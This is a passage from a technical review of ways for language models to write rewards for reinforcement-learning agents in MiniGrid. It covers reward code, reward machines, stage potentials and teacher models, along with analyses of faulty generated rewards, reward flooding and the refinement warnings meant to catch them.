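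The researchers then altered only the frames that the vision-language model saw, leaving the agent's observations and the rules of the game unchanged. In one version, keys might look like lava and doors like boxes. In the other, abstract patterns replaced all the objects. Agents learned more slowly in both cases, and with the abstract patterns they did no better than with the standard method. This repeats the experiment of Dubey and colleagues with a model in place of the human player, and again the benefit depended on recognisable objects. However, the model only judged attempts that had already happened and didn't have to name the steps in advance.

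### Whether the models already knew MiniGrid

A language model may also have learned about DoorKey itself. MiniGrid's code has been public since 2018, and many papers describe its tasks. Wang and colleagues say they cannot tell whether their models saw MiniGrid's code or descriptions of it during training. Their results therefore show that the models can use an interface they are given, but the models might do worse on an unfamiliar family of tasks.

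With the shorter instructions, some generated functions used the wrong numbers for MiniGrid's actions, which is some evidence against perfect recall of its code. But a model could forget those numbers and still remember, from any of the papers, that DoorKey requires a key.

Renaming the objects might not show whether the model is relying on recall of MiniGrid. When *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* replaced the names in Blocksworld with random strings, QwQ-32B recognised the puzzle and translated the strings back, probably because its training data included a similar version. A better test would also change the rules, for instance by having a ball unlock the door, and state the new rule in the description. If the model's rewards remained as good, recall of MiniGrid could not explain it. Wang and colleagues didn't run such a test.

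### Detecting the events

A MiniGrid reward function can detect an opened door from either the door's number in the observation or the text about the latest event. Haiku's first function for DoorKey 8×8 checked the event text for the words "opened door".

Wang and colleagues tested how much that text matters by removing it from both the instructions and the information available during training. Haiku wrote new reward functions and refined them up to three times, and each condition had five seeds.

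| Task | With event text | Without event text |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 96.6% | 94.4% |
| KeyCorridor | 55.2% | 86.8% |

Without the text, the agents did 2.2 points worse on DoorKey, which is within the noise. Wang and colleagues explain that the model can infer progress from changes in what the agent carries. On KeyCorridor, the agents did 31.6 points better without the text. After reading the generated functions, Wang and colleagues suspect the text can lead Haiku to write overly specific conditions. For example, KeyCorridor has more than one door, so a check for "opened door" may respond to the wrong one.

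The KeyCorridor result is too noisy to show that event text hurts performance. With the text, the standard deviation between seeds was 41 points, which gives the average of five seeds a standard error of about 18. The difference between the two conditions is less than twice that, even before counting the uncertainty in the condition without text. Haiku also wrote the rewards for each condition independently, so one group may have got better functions. The main experiment used the same procedure with event text and reached 86.7% over ten seeds, so repeating the procedure changed the average about as much as removing the text did. The test does support the claim that no single field is essential, as long as the reward function has some reliable record of what happened.

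Without such a record, detection becomes a real source of error. Sharony and colleagues checked their vision-language model against the simulator. Of the clips it marked, 92% contained a key pickup, a door opening or an arrival at the goal, but it missed 38% of the clips that contained one of these events. When they deliberately moved a quarter of the marks to the wrong clips, agents still reached 100% success on DoorKey 16×16. With half of the marks moved, the success rate fell to 40%. Errors in a reward function are probably more harmful, because an agent can learn to repeat whatever triggers a mistaken reward, while a wrongly marked clip only wastes some training.

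### What naming the steps saves

Naming the steps with a language model is cheap. Wang and colleagues estimate that the 466 requests in their comparison of three language models cost $9.49 in total, or about two cents each. One reward function takes one to four requests, not counting retries.

How much training an agent needs to find the steps by trial is harder to establish, because published results differ. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, neither PPO alone nor PPO with RND solved DoorKey 8×8. But *RLeXplore* (2024), which describes a software library of novelty bonuses, reports much better results on the same task. After a million steps, the average reward per episode was 0.22 for PPO alone, 0.82 with RND and 0.95 with RE3, a bonus for observations unlike others the agent has collected. The reward for a DoorKey episode is at most 1, so an average of 0.82 means the agent succeeded in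 at least 82% of episodes.

That is about half as many steps as Wang and colleagues' agents could take. Implementation details seem to matter a great deal, because an earlier study that *RLeXplore* cites got an average of 0 with RND after the same number of steps. On DoorKey 8×8, a language model may save no more than a million simulated steps compared with a well-tuned novelty bonus. The fourth premise is stronger for physical robots and for harder tasks, where exploration uses far more resources. Even then, the agent still has to earn the first bonus by chance, because the language model only names the step and doesn't perform it.

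### Arbitrary rules, misleading names and steps without a name

Knowing what an object is for doesn't always reveal how to use it. In one version of the game by Dubey and colleagues, the ladders looked normal, but players had to alternate between left and right to climb them. The average time doubled to 3.6 minutes. Similarly, an agent in MiniGrid can carry only one object, so it must put its key down before it can pick up a box. General knowledge about keys doesn't suggest this, so the model has to find the rule in the description or remember it from training.

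Misleading cues about what objects are for can be worse than no cues. Players took 6.1 minutes when the pictures had swapped meanings and 4.3 minutes when the pictures had no meaning. QwQ-32B did worst on Blocksworld when the new names together suggested another activity, such as gardening or a court case, and better when the names didn't fit together.

Knowing what objects are for can also make players miss a better goal. Dubey and colleagues gave 30 people a small game with a robot, a visible princess and rewards in hidden places. The players went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did. A language model that also assumed the princess was the goal would write a reward that led the agent past the hidden rewards.

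Finally, some necessary steps have no common name. In BlockedUnlockPickup, the agent has to move a ball away from the door. BabyAI has no message for clearing a doorway, and in the similar ObstructedMaze-1Q it describes this step as "pick up the ball", the same words it uses for the final goal of the task. The step is complete only when the ball lies somewhere that leaves the door free, so an agent could earn a bonus for the pickup and put the ball straight back.

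A reward function could check whether the tile in front of the door is empty, but the interface doesn't supply the positions of the door and the ball, so the function would have to compute them from the visible tiles. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, no condition got above 0.8% on this task. Even the hand-crafted reward didn't, though its human author could presumably work out every step, so the lack of a name is unlikely to be the only obstacle.

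## Ways to turn a language model's knowledge into a reward

A list such as "key, then door, then goal" can't train an agent until a program turns it into rewards at the right steps. Earlier methods learned that program from examples. ELLA, by Mirchandani and colleagues, trains one network to recognise when the agent has completed a simple instruction such as "pick up the key", and another to judge which simple instructions matter for the full task. The agent gets a bonus for completing a relevant instruction. EAGER, which Carta and colleagues published in 2022, hides a word of the task's instruction to make a question. The agent gets a bonus when a separate network, trained on demonstrations, can answer the question from what the agent has done.

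A large language model can supply the order of the steps without such examples. Researchers have used its answer in at least four forms:

| Form | What the language model writes | How often it is called | What a program must detect | What protects the original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward code | A function that computes the reward after every step | One to four times per function | Whatever the function checks for | Nothing in general |
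| Reward machine | An automaton, a test for each event and a description of each stage | A few rounds of drafting per task | Every event in the automaton | Conditions on the rewards, which someone must check |
| Ordered stages | A list that assigns every place on the map to a stage | Once per map | Where the agent is | Potential-based shaping, with a small deviation |
| Teacher | A sequence of subgoals for one layout | Once per episode, or only for a sample of layouts | Completion of the current subgoal | A low weight on the added reward |

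### Reward code

Wang and colleagues ask the language model for a Python function that runs after every step of the agent. It has seven inputs:

- `obs`: the agent's 7×7 view after the action, with three numbers per tile
- `action`: the action just taken, as a number from 0 to 6
- `reward`: the environment's own reward for the step
- `terminated` and `truncated`: whether the episode has just ended, and whether the step limit was the reason
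- `info`: named fields, including the agent's position and direction, what it is carrying, a text about the latest event, the step count and the step limit
- `state`: a memory that starts each episode empty and carries over from one step to the next

The function returns the step's reward and the updated memory. Without the memory, it could not distinguish the first key pickup from later ones.

The following function, written for this explanation, gives a milestone bonus for the key and another for the door:

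```python
def reward_fn(obs, action, reward, terminated, truncated, info, state):
    front = (3, 5)                            # the tile facing the agent
    kind, colour, condition = obs[front]
    total = reward

    if info.get("carrying_type") == "key" and not state.get("key_paid"):
        state["key_paid"] = True
        total += 0.2

    door_open = kind == 4 and condition == 0  # 4 = door, 0 = open
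    if door_open and not state.get("door_paid"):
        state["door_paid"] = True
        total += 0.3

    return total, state
```

DoorKey has only one door, and it starts locked, so the first time it is open the agent must have unlocked it. The agent is then facing the door, which is why checking a single tile is enough. Here is what an agent would earn in an episode of DoorKey 8×8 in which it fumbles the key once:

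| Step | What happens | Environment's reward | Added bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Picks up the key | 0 | 0.2 |
| 7 | Drops it | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | Picks it up again | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | Unlocks the door | 0 | 0.3 |
| 24 | Reaches the green square | 0.966 | 0 |
| All other steps | Turns and walks | 0 | 0 |

The total is 1.466, or about 1.22 after discounting to the first step. If the agent had unlocked the door and then wandered until the step limit, it would have earned 0.5, and the episode would still have counted as a failure in the success rate.

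Before training starts, a validator runs each generated function on dummy inputs. It allows only basic operations and no imports. If the function fails, the language model is given the error and can try up to three more times. In the comparison of three language models, Haiku and Opus 5 had no rejected attempts, while DeepSeek V4 Pro had 29, against 80 accepted functions. Of those 29 rejected attempts, 14 had no function that the validator could find, and 11 contained an import. These checks only catch code that breaks, so a function that checks for an open door on the wrong tile would pass, and the agent would never earn the bonus.

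Code is the most flexible of the four forms because it can express any rule that the inputs allow. For the same reason, it comes with no general guarantee, and Wang and colleagues don't require their generated rewards to be based on a potential.

### Reward machines

A reward machine makes the order of the steps explicit. It is a small automaton that is always in one stage, moves to another stage when a certain event occurs, and gives a reward for the move. Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, had the language model GPT-4o write such machines. Its machine for DoorKey has four stages:

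| Current stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The agent holds the key | Has key | 0.2 |
| Has key | The agent no longer holds the key | Start | −0.2 |
| Has key | The door is open | Door open | 0.3 |
| Door open | The agent is on the goal square | Finished | 1.0 |

The agent trains on the sum of these rewards and the environment's own. In the episode above, dropping the key at step 7 would subtract 0.2 from the reward, and picking it up at step 8 would add it back. The Python function gives no reward or penalty for either event.

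The language model writes the machine in several rounds:

1. A generator model reads a description of the task and drafts the automaton in a fixed text format, with as few stages as possible. Its events must be true-or-false statements about the situation, such as "the agent holds the key", rather than actions.
2. A critic model looks for missing cases, steps in the wrong order and rewards that the agent could exploit. The generator then revises its draft. A person can take the critic's place in any round.
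3. The generator writes a short Python test for each event, and a critic reviews the tests.
4. Each stage gets an instruction in ordinary language, such as "pick up the blue key". An embedding model turns the instruction into a list of numbers, which the agent receives along with its observation.

The last step removes a weakness of the milestone bonus, which is that an agent trained on the Python function usually can't observe whether it has already earned the bonus for the key. With a reward machine, the agent can always observe its current stage. Similar instructions also produce similar numbers, so what the agent learns about fetching a blue key can help it fetch a red one.

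Castanver and colleagues tested this second benefit in XLand-MiniGrid, a collection of grid tasks with changing rules. When one agent had to learn up to ten tasks at once, it did well only with both rewards and descriptions. Without the descriptions it had no information about its current subgoal, and without the rewards it had too little feedback to learn from. In a demonstration, an agent trained on two tasks was given a new reward machine for a third task that recombined familiar subgoals, and solved it without further training.

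The two models needed no human help with DoorKey, which took three rounds, or with BlockedUnlockPickup. For KeyCorridor-S3R3, the first machine had too few rewards, and a person suggested rewarding progress such as crossing doors or entering new rooms. In another task, the machine did not account for the agent dropping the key. Castanver and colleagues list that task as UnlockPickup, but it is probably UnlockToUnlock, because a transition they attribute to the UnlockPickup machine appears only in the machine they print for UnlockToUnlock.

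#### Results in MiniGrid

In UnlockToUnlock, the agent must fetch a key and open a door to reach a second key, which opens the door to the room with the target ball. The machine gives 0.1 for each key, 0.2 for each door and 0.3 for entering the last room. It also has a reward of 1 for picking up the ball, but it reaches its final stage and stops giving rewards once the agent enters the room. The agent nearly always has to enter before it can pick up the ball, so only the environment rewards it for the pickup.

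Castanver and colleagues trained DQN agents for up to 10 million steps, with three seeds per condition. With reward machines, the agents reached nearly the maximum reward on UnlockToUnlock, BlockedUnlockPickup and KeyCorridor. Plain DQN, DQN with a curiosity bonus, and a language model that chose the actions itself made no progress on these tasks. In UnlockToUnlock, the agent first learned to collect the machine's rewards, and its success rate rose sharply only once it could do so reliably. The agent learned DoorKey faster, and its performance levelled off after about 300,000 steps.

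The BlockedUnlockPickup result stands out because no condition in the experiments of Wang and colleagues got above 0.8% on that task. The machine itself is not especially clever. It gives 0.2 for picking up the ball that blocks the door, but nothing for putting it somewhere useful. Other differences between the experiments could matter more:

- The agents had up to 10 million steps, about six times as many as those of Wang and colleagues.
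- They trained with DQN, which stores past experience and reuses it, whereas PPO soon discards it.
- They received a description of their current stage.
- The event tests read the simulator's entire grid, so they could detect an open door anywhere on the map.

The layouts may have been easier too. Castanver and colleagues tested DoorKey with fixed and changing layouts, and the reward machine helped in both. But the machine for KeyCorridor refers to a purple and a red door, and the one for UnlockToUnlock refers to yellow and red objects. MiniGrid normally draws these colours at random for each layout, so each agent on these two tasks probably trained on a single layout.

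The experiment also lacks a machine written by a person, so it shows that agents with GPT-4o's machines can learn tasks that the other agents couldn't, but not whether those machines are better or worse than a human designer's. Another baseline shows that the form of the model's answer matters. CLIP, a model that compares images with text, rewarded agents at every step based on how well the picture of the grid matched a description of the finished task. These agents made no progress on any task. Castanver and colleagues suspect that CLIP has trouble with spatial relations and with pictures as abstract as MiniGrid's.

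#### When the guarantee holds

Castanver and colleagues argue that a reward machine leaves the best policy unchanged if no loop through its stages has a positive total reward and the final reward is larger than everything the agent can collect without finishing. They state that all their machines meet the first condition, and that the guarantee covers the machines they generated.

The printed rewards don't quite support this. In DoorKey, the rewards for picking up and dropping the key cancel only without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, repeating the loop for a whole episode earns about 0.1, which is less than the agent gets for reaching the goal in a reasonable time. In KeyCorridor, the agent can collect 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.55 before the final reward of 0.5, which breaks the second condition unless the environment's own reward counts towards the final one. UnlockToUnlock has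 the same problem, with 0.6 available before a final reward of 0.3. The agents finished these tasks anyway, so the gaps did no visible harm, but a designer who wants the guarantee has to check the numbers.

Larger language models write correct reward machines more often. Castanver and colleagues had open models of different sizes write machines for 1,000 XLand-MiniGrid tasks, and another language model judged the results. Mistral-Small was better at writing the automaton than at writing the tests for its events. The judge's verdict is weaker evidence than a training run, because a machine can look correct and still reward the wrong thing.

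### Ordered stages as a potential

The STO-RL method of Gu and colleagues asks the language model for less. The model divides the map into stages and lists the cells that belong to each. For a U-shaped maze, ChatGPT 5.0 put the top corridor in stage 1, the connecting passage in stage 2 and the bottom corridor with the goal in stage 3. To find the agent's stage, the program only has to look up its cell in the list. Gu and colleagues then give each state the potential

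Φ = −(t/T) · (1/k)

where t is the current step, T the step limit and k the number of the stage. The agent's added reward is the discounted change in this potential.

Suppose T is 100, the discount factor is 0.991, and the agent is in stage 1 at step 10. Its potential is −0.1. If it is still in stage 1 one step later, the added reward is

0.991 · (−0.11) + 0.1 ≈ −0.009

and if it has entered stage 2, the added reward is

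0.991 · (−0.055) + 0.1 ≈ 0.045

Every step without progress therefore brings a small penalty, and every advance brings a positive reward. Entering stage 2 at step 50 would give a reward of 0.247, but only because it cancels most of the penalty that has built up by then. However, Gu and colleagues prove that two successful attempts of the same length have the same return, regardless of when they reached the intermediate stages.

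The proof also shows a small departure from the standard theorem, which requires the potential to be 0 when the episode ends. Here the potential is −L/(T·K) at the goal, where L is the length of the attempt and K is the number of stages. For a 20-step success in FourRooms, the penalty is about 0.06. Longer successes have larger penalties, so the shaping favours short routes, as discounting does.

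#### What the stages gain

STO-RL trains the agent offline, using only recorded attempts. Gu and colleagues collected 1,000 attempts per task by mixing an expert's actions with random ones. They labelled every recorded step with its stage, replaced the sparse rewards with the shaped ones, and trained a policy with IQL, an existing offline method.

On two small grid tasks, FourRooms and a walk along a cliff, every method reached a 100% success rate and found the same shortest path. STO-RL only needed fewer training iterations. The clearer gains came in two mazes where the agent steers a rolling ball by pushing it:

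| Method | Success rate, U-shaped maze | Success rate, medium maze |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded attempts | 49% | 51% |
| IQL on the sparse reward | 24% | 17% |
| Imitation, with the same stages as STO-RL | 21% | 58% |
| HIQL, which learns its own subgoals | 47% | 38% |
| STO-RL | 68% | 55% |

The comparison with IQL is the most informative because STO-RL uses the same training method and differs only in the rewards. In the medium maze, imitation succeeded slightly more often than STO-RL but took about 26 more steps on average.

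These experiments don't test whether the stages help an agent find a goal it has never reached, because 14% of the recorded attempts in FourRooms and about half in the other tasks had already succeeded. The shaping made it easier to learn from those successes, but an agent in DoorKey 8×8 has to reach the goal before it has any successes to learn from.

A potential also tolerates mistakes in the list. In the medium maze, ChatGPT made a dead end the third of four stages, although the shortest route skips it. An agent that enters the dead end earns a reward but loses it on the way out, and moving directly from stage 2 to stage 4 earns more. Gu and colleagues also got competitive results with stages from Grok 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max, some of which contained similar errors. For the cliff task, ChatGPT assigned one cell to two stages despite an instruction not to, so the program still had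 to determine which stage applied.

To apply the method to DoorKey, the language model would have to write a rule based on what the agent is carrying and whether the door is open, much like the tests in the Python function. A list of cells would not be enough, because the same tile belongs to a different stage once the agent has the key, and each episode has a new layout. The potential would then replace the one-time bonuses.

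### A language model as teacher

The three forms above fix the reward before training begins. A language model acting as a teacher instead sets subgoals for each layout. At the start of an episode, it sees the complete grid, including the parts the agent can't see, and lists the objects the agent should reach, in order. The agent earns a reward for each subgoal it completes, with more for completing it quickly, and then gets the next subgoal.

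Researchers tested this with PPO on six MiniGrid tasks from the MultiRoom, KeyCorridor and ObstructedMaze families. The teachers were open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, and the agent received its current subgoal in one of three ways:

- As a position: the number of tiles to the target along each axis, such as three to the right and two up.
- As an object: the same three numbers for type, colour and condition that MiniGrid uses in the agent's view.
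- As language: a sentence such as "pick up the yellow key", which an embedding model turns into 384 numbers.

Objects worked well when the target was in or near the agent's view. In the largest KeyCorridor, where the key can be far away, agents given positions needed about 40% fewer steps than agents given sentences. A position gives the agent a direction even when it can't see the target, although the direction may lead into a wall.

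Calling a language model in every episode is slow. A simulator can finish one to three 1,000-step episodes per second, while a large model may take two to five seconds to give a single answer. The researchers therefore asked each model about a sample of layouts and measured how often and how badly its answers were wrong. During training, a fast surrogate produced subgoals with the same kinds of error.

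The Llama surrogate works only if a program can already supply the correct subgoals, because it introduces realistic mistakes into correct answers. The training runs therefore show how well an agent learns from a teacher as accurate as Llama, but most of the subgoals came from that program rather than from Llama. Training with simulated errors still helped when the real Llama later supplied the subgoals as positions. Agents trained with the surrogate succeeded in 98% of episodes, compared with 73% for agents trained on perfect subgoals.

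The researchers report that agents with the Llama surrogate needed 90 to 99% fewer steps than agents trained with AMIGo and L-AMIGo. Both baselines have to learn which goals to set from scratch, while the new teacher starts with a nearly correct sequence of subgoals. In several tasks the baselines still hadn't succeeded after a billion steps, although L-AMIGo did well on similar tasks in the experiments of Mu and colleagues. The speed-up therefore measures the value of starting with those subgoals instead of none. It is weak evidence on whether a teacher is better than a single reward function with the same subgoals.

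A further test suggests that the rewards help agents more than seeing the subgoals does. Agents that were shown their subgoals but not rewarded for completing them failed on four of the six tasks. Agents that were rewarded without being shown the subgoals learned all six, though some tasks took somewhat more training. These agents can also act without a language model after training, as can those trained on a Python function.

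## Faults in the rewards that models write, and their repair

A generated reward function can run without errors and still teach the agent the wrong behaviour. Wang and colleagues examined one-shot functions from their shorter instructions and found three kinds of fault:

- Reward flooding: small rewards on every step add up to more than the reward for finishing.
- Misuse of the interface: the function misreads the action numbers or relies on information that the environment doesn't supply.
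- Weak bonuses: the added rewards are too small to affect what the agent learns.

The first two were common. The third was rare and hard to distinguish from a training run that failed for another reason. As a check, the researchers also had a language model label the functions. When the model assigned one of the two common faults, its label matched theirs in 32 of 34 cases, but across all categories the labels matched only 71% of the time.

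### Reward flooding

One reward function for DoorKey 8×8 gave the agent 0.02 for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in about 5% of episodes, only slightly more than the 2.3% for PPO without any added reward.

An episode can last 640 steps, so this bonus can add up to

640 × 0.02 = 12.8

while reaching the goal brings at most 1. After 50 forward steps, the agent has already earned as much as the goal could ever give it. Discounting makes the difference much smaller but doesn't remove it:

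| Behaviour | Total reward | Value at the first step, with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose "forward" on every step | 12.8 | 2.00 |
| Walk in circles, turning after every forward step | 6.4 | 1.00 |
| Reach the goal at step 20, with 10 forward steps | 1.17 | 0.98 |
| Reach the goal at step 50, with 25 forward steps | 1.43 | 0.96 |

The first row assumes that the function checks only the action, so pushing against a wall also counts. Even without that loophole, walking in circles is worth slightly more than a quick success. The two values are close because the bonus is at the limit for repeatable rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, such rewards must average less than a hundredth of the reward at the goal, and a bonus of 0.02 on every second step averages exactly 0.01.

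A forward bonus of 0.005 would make reaching the goal the best policy again, but the agent might still learn to circle first. It earns the bonus within its first few steps, long before it reaches the goal by chance, and the bonus doesn't reward picking up the key.

### Misused inputs and weak bonuses

According to the Farama Foundation's page on DoorKey, actions 0 and 1 turn the agent and action 2 moves it forward. In their shorter instructions, Wang and colleagues call the first two "left" and "right", which are easy to mistake for movement in those directions. A reward function based on this mistake might reward action 0 as a step toward a key on the left, and the agent could then collect the reward by spinning on the spot.

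Made-up field names can be harder to detect. If a function calls `info.get("door_open")` and the field doesn't exist, Python returns `None` instead of raising an error, so the function passes validation but never gives the bonus for the door. With `info["door_open"]`, the function would crash on the dummy inputs and the validator would reject it.

A complete description of the interface seems to prevent models from using wrong action numbers and undocumented fields. In the comparison of three language models, which used such a description, every first and final function passed an automatic check for both mistakes. The check can't detect a function that uses a real field incorrectly, such as one that rewards the agent for opening the wrong door in KeyCorridor.

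Weak bonuses are harder to define because there is no fixed size below which a bonus is too small. Many versions of PPO rescale the differences between actual and predicted rewards in each batch, so a small bonus can have a large effect if it is the only reward in the batch. Its size matters more when the batch contains other rewards too. This may be partly why Wang and colleagues found this fault difficult to identify.

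### Rewards for subgoals the agent hasn't reached

A function can also reward the agent for a subgoal that it hasn't completed. This false payment is a particular risk when a vision-language model judges progress from images. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, studied a common method in which the model turns the agent's recent behaviour and the current instruction into two lists of numbers, a and b. The reward depends on their cosine similarity:

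similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The similarity is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A high value means the model associates the behaviour with the instruction, but the agent may not have carried it out. Huang and colleagues describe two sources of error. Instructions that share most of their words, such as taking a red pill and taking a blue one, can get similar lists even though they lead to different states. The similarity also largely fails to reflect whether the agent has completed every step and in what order, so an agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine may earn the reward for only picking up the tool.

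To test this, they altered matching pairs of recordings and instructions so that the two no longer matched. The similarity scores stayed high when they reversed the recording, added "do not" to the instruction, swapped two steps or left one out.

False rewards also disrupt the order of the subgoals. In the two tested methods, the program moves on to the next instruction once the rewards for the current one reach a set total. Enough false rewards for "get the key" would therefore make the program start rewarding the agent for opening the door while the key is still on the floor.

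Huang and colleagues trained PPO agents on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a MiniGrid task of visiting objects in sequence, and Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. Of the two reward methods, Pixl2R uses the latest image and ELLM- uses changes over time. The repaired versions give a reward only once per instruction, and only if the similarity to the instruction passes a high threshold. They also subtract the share of recent steps on which the instruction seemed fulfilled, so an instruction that passes the threshold on 30% of those steps brings a reward of 0.7 instead of 1. The scores in the table measure performance across each game's subtasks, and higher is better.

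| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus (DEIR) | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R, repaired | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| ELLM-, repaired | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R, repaired, with novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM-, repaired, with novelty bonus | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

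Without the repair, both methods scored lower than PPO alone in all three games. The agents in Montezuma's Revenge earned rewards for falling off cliffs. The repair tripled Pixl2R's score in MiniGrid, but the novelty bonus alone scored higher, and combining the two added almost nothing. In Crafter, every version with a vision-language model scored lower than PPO alone. The combination was clearly better than the novelty bonus only in Montezuma's Revenge.

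Huang and colleagues also argue that false rewards are worse than missing ones. They compared a reward function that left out x% of the correct rewards with one that gave all of them but added a false reward of 0.1 at x% of the locations on the map. The false rewards did more harm. But a map has far more locations than subgoals, so the same percentage means many more errors in the second case. Their supporting theorem gives an upper limit on how far a policy can fall short of the best one, which is consistent with false rewards doing more harm but doesn't prove that they must.

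Newer models still make such mistakes. In an example from *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to a robot that was supposed to place a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel. It also gave only two points out of five to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes an agent that collected more and more reward from a vision-language model in a simulated assembly task without ever completing it.

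Stricter thresholds help here too. *VLAW* (2026) found that a vision-language model was too optimistic when asked whether an attempt had succeeded. Counting an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced the false positives in a sample of 40 attempts. With a higher threshold, however, the agent misses some rewards it has earned.

Wang and colleagues' functions avoid most of these errors because they read what the agent is carrying directly from the simulator. They can still reward the agent when they shouldn't if the condition for the reward is wrong.

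### How refinement works

Refinement uses probe runs of 500 episodes to look for such faults. If the success rate is below 95%, a program compares it and the mean reward per episode with fixed thresholds, and adds a warning if the results match a known pattern. Haiku then revises its code, at most three times, before full training begins.

The refinement instructions given to Haiku include a standing list of common faults: rewarding every step, mistaking action numbers for directions, and using a bonus of 0.1, which may be too small. The list also includes advice to track progress by the agent's position.

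Only two warnings can appear after a probe run of 500 episodes:

| Warning | Mean reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Above 0.5 | Below 0.2 |
| Shaping too weak | Below 0.1 | Below 0.1 |

A third rule, for learning that has stalled, applies only after more than 1,000 episodes.

The function that rewarded forward steps fits the first pattern, since its agent earned a lot but rarely finished. Misuse of the interface has no warning of its own. An agent that earns rewards by spinning would trigger the first warning, and one that never gets its bonuses because of a wrong field name would trigger the second. The second warning would then be misleading, because larger bonuses don't help an agent that never receives them.

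The first warning can also appear when the reward is working as intended. Suppose a function gives 0.2 for the key and 0.3 for the door. After 500 episodes, the agent opens the door in 90% of episodes but reaches the goal in only 10%. Its mean reward is about

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.97 ≈ 0.55

and its success rate is below 0.2, so the program reports reward hacking. In fact, the agent has learned two of the three steps and may only need more training. A revision at this point could remove the very bonuses that got it that far.

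### One DoorKey run

Wang and colleagues print the first and last functions from one DoorKey 8×8 run and summarise the versions in between.

| Version | What the function added or changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door, plus 0.01 for every step holding the key before the door is open, and a penalty of 0.02 per step in the last fifth of the episode | 29% after 500 episodes |
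| First revision | Removed the bonus for holding the key, added one for reaching a new furthest position along the x-axis | 67% after 500 episodes |
| Second revision | Raised the door bonus to 0.3, tracked progress separately in each room, added a penalty for staying on one tile for more than 60 steps | 78% after 500 episodes |
| Final function | See below | 99% after 3,000 episodes |

The first function contains a milder case of reward flooding. The instructions asked for one-time bonuses, but Haiku's function also rewards the agent for every step it holds the key. An agent that picks up the key at step 6 and never opens the door collects a reward of about 4 over the episode, even after the late penalty.

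With discounting, holding the key indefinitely is worth about 1. Opening the door ends this reward and gives 0.25 plus the chance of reaching the goal. That is slightly better for an agent that already knows the way to the green square, but worse for one that would need another 40 steps to find it. The bonus therefore discourages the agent from entering the second room when it most needs to explore there.

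The final function is simpler than its description suggests. Wang and colleagues list position tracking among its main improvements, but the printed code only records how far the agent gets and never rewards it. The bonus from the first revision must have disappeared in a later one. The final function gives 0.2 for the key and 0.3 for the door, and subtracts 0.05 for each step after the agent has spent more than 60 on the same tile. The two bonuses are ordinary milestone rewards, so the most important repair may have been to delete the bonus for holding the key.

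The run also provides little evidence about the warnings, because the success rate never fell below 29% and so neither warning could have appeared. Haiku made its revisions using only its own code, the two numbers and the standing list, which forbids rewards on every step.

The rise from 78% to 99% doesn't measure the effect of the last revision either, because the final agent trained for six times as many episodes and the procedure doesn't include a probe run for a third revision. The second version might also have reached 99% with full training.

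### Testing the warnings

To find out which warnings matter, Wang and colleagues switched off one rule at a time and repeated the whole procedure with three seeds per condition. The table gives the average success rates.

| Task | All rules | Without the reward-hacking warning | Without the weak-shaping warning | Without the rule for stalled learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 5×5 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
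| DoorKey 8×8 | 93% | 95% | 64% | 97% |
| KeyCorridor | 71% | 100% | 100% | 18% |
| UnlockPickup | 21% | 25% | 23% | 23% |

Removing the reward-hacking warning raised the success rate on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. Wang and colleagues suspect that false alarms had led Haiku to damage reward functions that were working. This is plausible because KeyCorridor has several intermediate steps to reward, so an agent can earn a lot of reward while its success rate is still low.

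However, the last column shows how unreliable these averages are. Removing the rule for stalled learning changes nothing in the procedure, because the rule can't apply to a probe run of 500 episodes, yet the KeyCorridor average fell by 53 points. With three seeds, one run that fails completely lowers the average by up to 33 points, which is more than either the gain on KeyCorridor or the loss on DoorKey 8×8 without the weak-shaping warning.

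Another test, however, gives some evidence against false alarms being the problem on KeyCorridor. Wang and colleagues varied the mean reward above which the reward-hacking warning appears, using up to five seeds per setting. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer, so it should have raised the success rate if they were the problem. Instead, the success rate fell from 74% with a threshold of 0.3 to 53% with 0.5 and 48% with 1.0. On DoorKey 8×8, it rose from 80% to 94% and 99% across the same thresholds. The standard deviations on KeyCorridor were 40 to 48 points, so these results don't establish that a higher threshold lowers success there either.

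The default procedure's average success rate on KeyCorridor ranged from 35% to 87% across experiments. Wang and colleagues recommend switching off the reward-hacking warning, or raising its threshold, when a probe run shows real progress. They kept the warning in their main experiment partly because they consider it a modest safeguard on UnlockPickup, although agents there did slightly better without it.

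The length of the probe run may matter more. These averages also come from three seeds each:

| Task | 300 episodes | 500 episodes | 800 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 67% | 100% | 98% |
| KeyCorridor | 49% | 40% | 100% |

All three KeyCorridor runs reached 100% when the probe runs lasted 800 episodes. A longer probe gives the agent more time to get from the intermediate rewards to the goal, so a good reward function is less likely to look bad. Three probe runs of this length take 2,400 episodes instead of 1,500, a moderate increase compared with the 3,000 episodes of full training.

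The evidence is still weak, since 300 episodes did slightly better than 500 on the same task. If six out of ten runs succeed with the default length, three successes in a row would happen by chance about one time in five. On DoorKey 8×8, the low average for 300 episodes comes from one run that failed completely.

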